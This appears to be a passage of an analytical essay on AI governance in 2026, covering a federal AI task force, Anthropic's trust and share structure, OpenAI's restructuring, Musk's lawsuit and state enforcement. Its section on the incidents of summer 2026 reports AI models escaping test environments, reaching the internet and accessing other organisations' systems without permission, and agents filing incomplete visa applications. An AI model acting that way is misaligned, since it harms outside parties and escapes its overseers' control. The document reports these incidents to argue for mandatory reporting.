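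If the auditor found the same fault in Claude, a public investigation would help Michael's argument in court, where he is defending his judgment that Anthropic is a threat to national security. The two companies could receive very different treatment for the same fault, and each decision would look like an ordinary use of discretion. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation gives this concern a factual basis.

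There is no evidence that anything like this has happened in the force or the FTC investigation. The investigation covers several developers, including OpenAI, a Pentagon supplier, so it looks less like punishment of one company. Combining the roles also has practical benefits. The Pentagon knows how models fail in real use, and a regulator that never hears from it would miss important faults. A customer can also demand a repair faster than a regulator can get a court order.

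Governments have separated such roles before. In 1974, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave reactor regulation to a separate body. The new regulator could still learn from the promoters but was no longer responsible for the industry's growth. The Super Intelligence Force could likewise keep exchanging information and leave decisions about a supplier's compliance to officials who do not buy from that supplier.

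### The incidents of summer 2026

The developers' own accidents are the best argument for a more active government. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their models escaped their test environments. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing between May and August.

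The people affected had signed no contract with the developer and had no say in its safety policy. A developer may also prefer not to tell them what happened, because admitting it could lead to lawsuits and lost sales. Clayton said in October that a company is responsible if its product breaks into a website, and that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat". He described telling Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems, which few people would call an abuse of power.

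The incidents justify going further than the Accord, which asks companies to prevent such break-ins but does not require them to tell the victim or the government when one occurs. The force is considering mandatory reporting of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a duty would apply to every developer in the same position, and companies would know in advance what it required. Anthropic also wants binding rules. It wrote in its February policy that outside bodies should decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether their arguments are good enough.

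None of this justifies an unexplained order against one company, or letting a customer control the investigation of its suppliers. A false accusation after a break-in could ruin a developer, and a friendly official could hide a real break-in, so the seriousness of the incidents makes impartial investigators more important. Congress could give the job to an agency that buys no models and has no duty to promote them, but after *Slaughter* the president could probably still dismiss whoever ran it. He cannot dismiss enforcers outside the federal executive, such as state attorneys general.

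## Company structures that depend on courts and attorneys general

State attorneys general supervise charities as well as enforcing AI laws. Because OpenAI began as a charity in 2015, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could demand conditions when it reorganised in 2025. They have much less power over Anthropic, which was a company from the start. Anthropic relies instead on an unusual trust, its founders and any shareholders willing to sue.

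### How Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, who appoint the chief executive. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors have good reason to put shareholders' financial interests first. To change this, Anthropic created a class of stock called Class T in 2023 and gave it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The stock lets the trust elect and remove some of the directors, and the company designed this power to grow until it covered a majority of the board.

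*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by three lawyers involved in the trust's design, describes its rules. Anthropic chose the first five trustees, who serve one-year terms. The trustees now choose their successors, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. They have no financial interest in Anthropic and can ask it for information. The company may refuse to protect confidential customer information, so the trustees could know little about military work.

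The first trustees included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from that group. In October 2026 the other trustees were Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair; Christopher Stubbs, a physicist; and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The fifth seat was empty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The criticism is fair if the trustees have to judge a dangerous model, but a former central banker may be better prepared than a safety researcher to resist a president.

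The trust also did not hold a board majority in practice. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), shortly before the company listed its shares, the trust could fill four of the seven board seats but had left one vacant. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by other shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. They would have to replace directors and hope the new ones dismissed him. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the company's prospectus also denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. If Amodei agreed to drop a usage restriction, the trustees could not directly overrule him.

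The 2023 design allowed three ways to amend the arrangement. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, with the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority rises over time. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" for an experimental structure. loops found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many votes it would take to abolish the trust.

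### What the listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five classes of stock in the prospectus, two of which consist of a single share each.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist | No set date |
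| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | After fewer than three founders remain |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No set date |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters | With Class F |
| N | Partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Becomes Class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

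The founders' share decides general shareholder votes and elects the directors whom the trust does not choose. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can direct it. If only three founders remained, two could direct it. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share follows the split among Class A votes.

The founders can keep control after most of them have left Anthropic. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that a 450-day transition begins only after the company has had fewer than three founders remaining for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic then cancels the founders' and employees' special shares without payment. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), its directors will serve staggered three-year terms after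 that, which would slow down anyone trying to take over the board.

Anthropic's governance structure protects its limits on military use from impatient investors. A fund manager who thinks the company should have kept its Pentagon contracts can sell his shares, but he cannot vote out the board. But an official who wants those limits removed needs to win over only a few people. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, so the trust may be a weaker obstacle than its board seats suggest.

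Anthropic's prospectus lists the government as a risk to its business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes a warning that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico, adds that Anthropic warns its public positions on AI safety might lead to investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect its staff.

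Companies list a wide range of risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are not evidence that officials plan any of this. But they do make it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't told of the risks. The prospectus also warns that Anthropic may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even if its share price falls.

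### Who can sue a public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Section 365 of the state's General Corporation Law requires their directors to weigh profit, the company's public purpose, and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

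The people affected cannot enforce that duty. Under Section 365, directors do not owe people a duty just because those people have an interest in the public purpose, so a protester whom the Pentagon tracked with Claude could not sue Anthropic's board for neglecting the company's mission. Section 367 allows only shareholders to sue, and they must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, in a listed company, shares with a market value of at least $2 million if that is less.

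Listing therefore made the ownership test much easier to meet. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of Anthropic is worth $30 billion. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price of $83, so none of them could have met the 2% test alone. An investor could meet the $2 million alternative with about 24,100 shares, which is more than most individuals can afford but easy for a pension fund.

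The trust probably could not sue under section 367, because its single Class T share is a tiny fraction of the outstanding stock and has no market value. It can remove the directors it elected, but if it failed to do so, only the company and groups of shareholders with large enough, long-held stakes would have the right under the 2023 agreement to enforce the trust's duties. Morley and colleagues present this as accountability for the trustees, though it relies on shareholders to oversee a body meant to balance their interests against everyone else's.

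Getting into court is also easier than winning. A director meets the balancing duty if the decision was informed, free of personal conflict and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose the Pentagon offered to restore Anthropic's contracts if the company dropped its restriction on autonomous weapons. If the directors took advice, debated the offer and accepted it, a pension fund that sued would probably lose. If they refused, an investor who sued over the lost revenue would probably lose too. The law lets the directors keep the restriction but does not require them to.

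### OpenAI's foundation and its two supervisors

OpenAI's founders promised donors a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. The nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and by 2024 investors wanted ordinary shares in it. OpenAI completed a restructuring on 28 October 2025 that turned the business into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove all of the business's directors.

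The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have gone to court to stop the change. Kathy Jennings of Delaware issued a statement of no objection instead, and Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. In return, OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- On safety and security matters, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
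- The safety and security committee belongs to the foundation and can stop the release of a model.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the board of the business.
- The foundation had a year to find at least two directors, including that chair, who do not also serve on the board of the business.
- OpenAI must give notice before it makes major changes to its governance.

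The rule on safety is stricter than the ordinary balancing duty. If the Pentagon threatened to cancel a contract and OpenAI's directors responded by releasing a model they knew to be unsafe, they could not defend themselves by saying they had weighed the lost revenue. The committee's power to stop a release also goes further than anything the White House Accord calls for from a board.

The conditions don't clearly cover the Pentagon's use of a model that works as intended. Tracking protesters with a reliable model may harm the public without being a "safety and security" matter, and OpenAI could call the terms of a defence contract an ordinary business decision. The foundation's independence was also limited at the start because the two boards had almost the same members. A director who approved a contract for the business would have had to supervise that same decision for the foundation.

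If Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, thought OpenAI had broken its commitments, she could withdraw her non-objection to its restructuring and ask the state's Court of Chancery to enforce the foundation's charitable purpose. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could sue under his state's charity law and use OpenAI's memorandum with his office as evidence of what the company had agreed to. Courts in such cases can order directors to comply, remove them or make them restore lost charitable assets. Members of the public can write to either office, but they generally can't bring the case themselves.

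### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding purpose as a private citizen. He co-founded OpenAI, gave it tens of millions of dollars and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had taken his money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business for private gain. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, so OpenAI could plausibly argue that he wanted to damage a rival.

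In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the restructuring while the case continued. She considered it a close question whether Musk's donations and emails had created a charitable trust that he could enforce. A donor to a charity usually gives up control of the money and has no more right than a stranger to supervise how the charity uses it, unless the donor attached conditions to the gift.

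The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted that finding. Because OpenAI won on timing, the verdict did not settle whether the restructuring was faithful to the founding purpose, or whether a donor who sued in time could have enforced that purpose.

Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when an organisation changes gradually. A donor may have little evidence at the first sign of change and may miss the deadline by waiting for proof. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring many charity cases, much longer than most private claimants have.

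### Where political pressure could work

An attorney general may decide not to act. In April 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office declined to join Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, saying it did not see how the suit served California's public interest. That was a defensible choice, since Musk had recently led a bid to buy control of OpenAI's assets and Bonta was already negotiating with the company. There is no sign that anyone in Washington influenced him.

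A state may hesitate to sue a developer for less defensible reasons, such as wanting to keep a large employer. OpenAI also promised Bonta that it would stay in California, which is good for the state's tax revenue but has little to do with the charity's mission. A president could add to the pressure by threatening the state's federal grants. Trump has done this over state AI laws, but not to protect a developer from charity enforcement.

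Selective state enforcement of AI companies' charters is hypothetical, but attorneys general have abused similar powers elsewhere. In 2023 Ken Paxton of Texas demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, after it reported that advertisements on Musk's platform X had appeared beside extremist posts. Federal courts blocked the demand as probable retaliation for the group's reporting. An attorney general with ambitions for higher office could similarly investigate OpenAI's foundation after the company refused a popular president's request. OpenAI could raise the First Amendment defence that worked for Media Matters, but answering the investigation would still take time and money.

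Changes in corporate law have already weakened these structures, though not because of pressure over AI. Until 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation needed a two-thirds vote to give up its status. Now it needs only the approval of its directors and a simple majority of the voting stock, unless its charter requires more. At Anthropic, a board elected mostly by the trust would have to propose the change, and the founders could then approve it with their 50.1% of the vote.

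In March 2025 Delaware also limited the company records that shareholders can demand, after Musk moved Tesla's incorporation to Texas and other companies threatened to follow. A pension fund that wanted to know why Anthropic's directors abandoned a restriction might now get the board's minutes but not the executives' emails. Delaware's legislators were responding to companies, but a federal government that wanted the same result could ask Congress to override state corporate law for AI developers. The preemption clause of the FRONTIER Act, the main federal AI bill of 2026, would not do so.

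Directors have already had to weigh government contracts against their company's mission, and the company's structure did not determine what they chose. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" standard while its foundation controlled the company. Anthropic refused that standard and lost its Pentagon business, but its charter would probably have allowed it to accept. The refusal depended on Amodei and the people around him, who believed in the restrictions. A later board could accept the standard under the same charter, especially if another exclusion threatened most of the company's revenue.

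The government could also put pressure on the people who choose the directors, although there is no evidence that it has. Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company, but they may still depend on the government in other ways. Lichtenberg notes that Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on national security. An official could end such a role without taking any action against Anthropic. A trustee who wanted to avoid that could favour directors more likely to settle with the Pentagon. If a trustee refused to do so, the others could soon replace him, because trustees serve one-year terms.

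### The case for state enforcement

Supporters of state enforcement can reply that every enforcer can be pressured, and that without attorneys general nobody outside OpenAI could hold it to its founding purpose. Musk's defeat supports the second point, because even a wealthy co-founder with good lawyers could not get a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed that purpose. Federal regulators are a poor substitute while the president can dismiss them. Voters elect the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and a president would have to influence both offices to be sure neither would sue.

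The attorneys general also changed OpenAI's plans. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would have left the nonprofit with shares in the business but no control over it. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices and with civic leaders, it decided to keep the nonprofit in control. Investors had strong financial reasons to want the original version, so the possibility of a lawsuit probably influenced the decision.

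The argument is weaker for Anthropic, which never held charitable assets for a state to protect. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a company that abuses its powers, but closing Anthropic over a change in its usage policy would be absurd. A shareholder lawsuit is more realistic, and since the listing, any investor with $2 million of Anthropic's shares has been able to bring one. However, the investor would be asking a judge to second-guess directors who have wide legal discretion.
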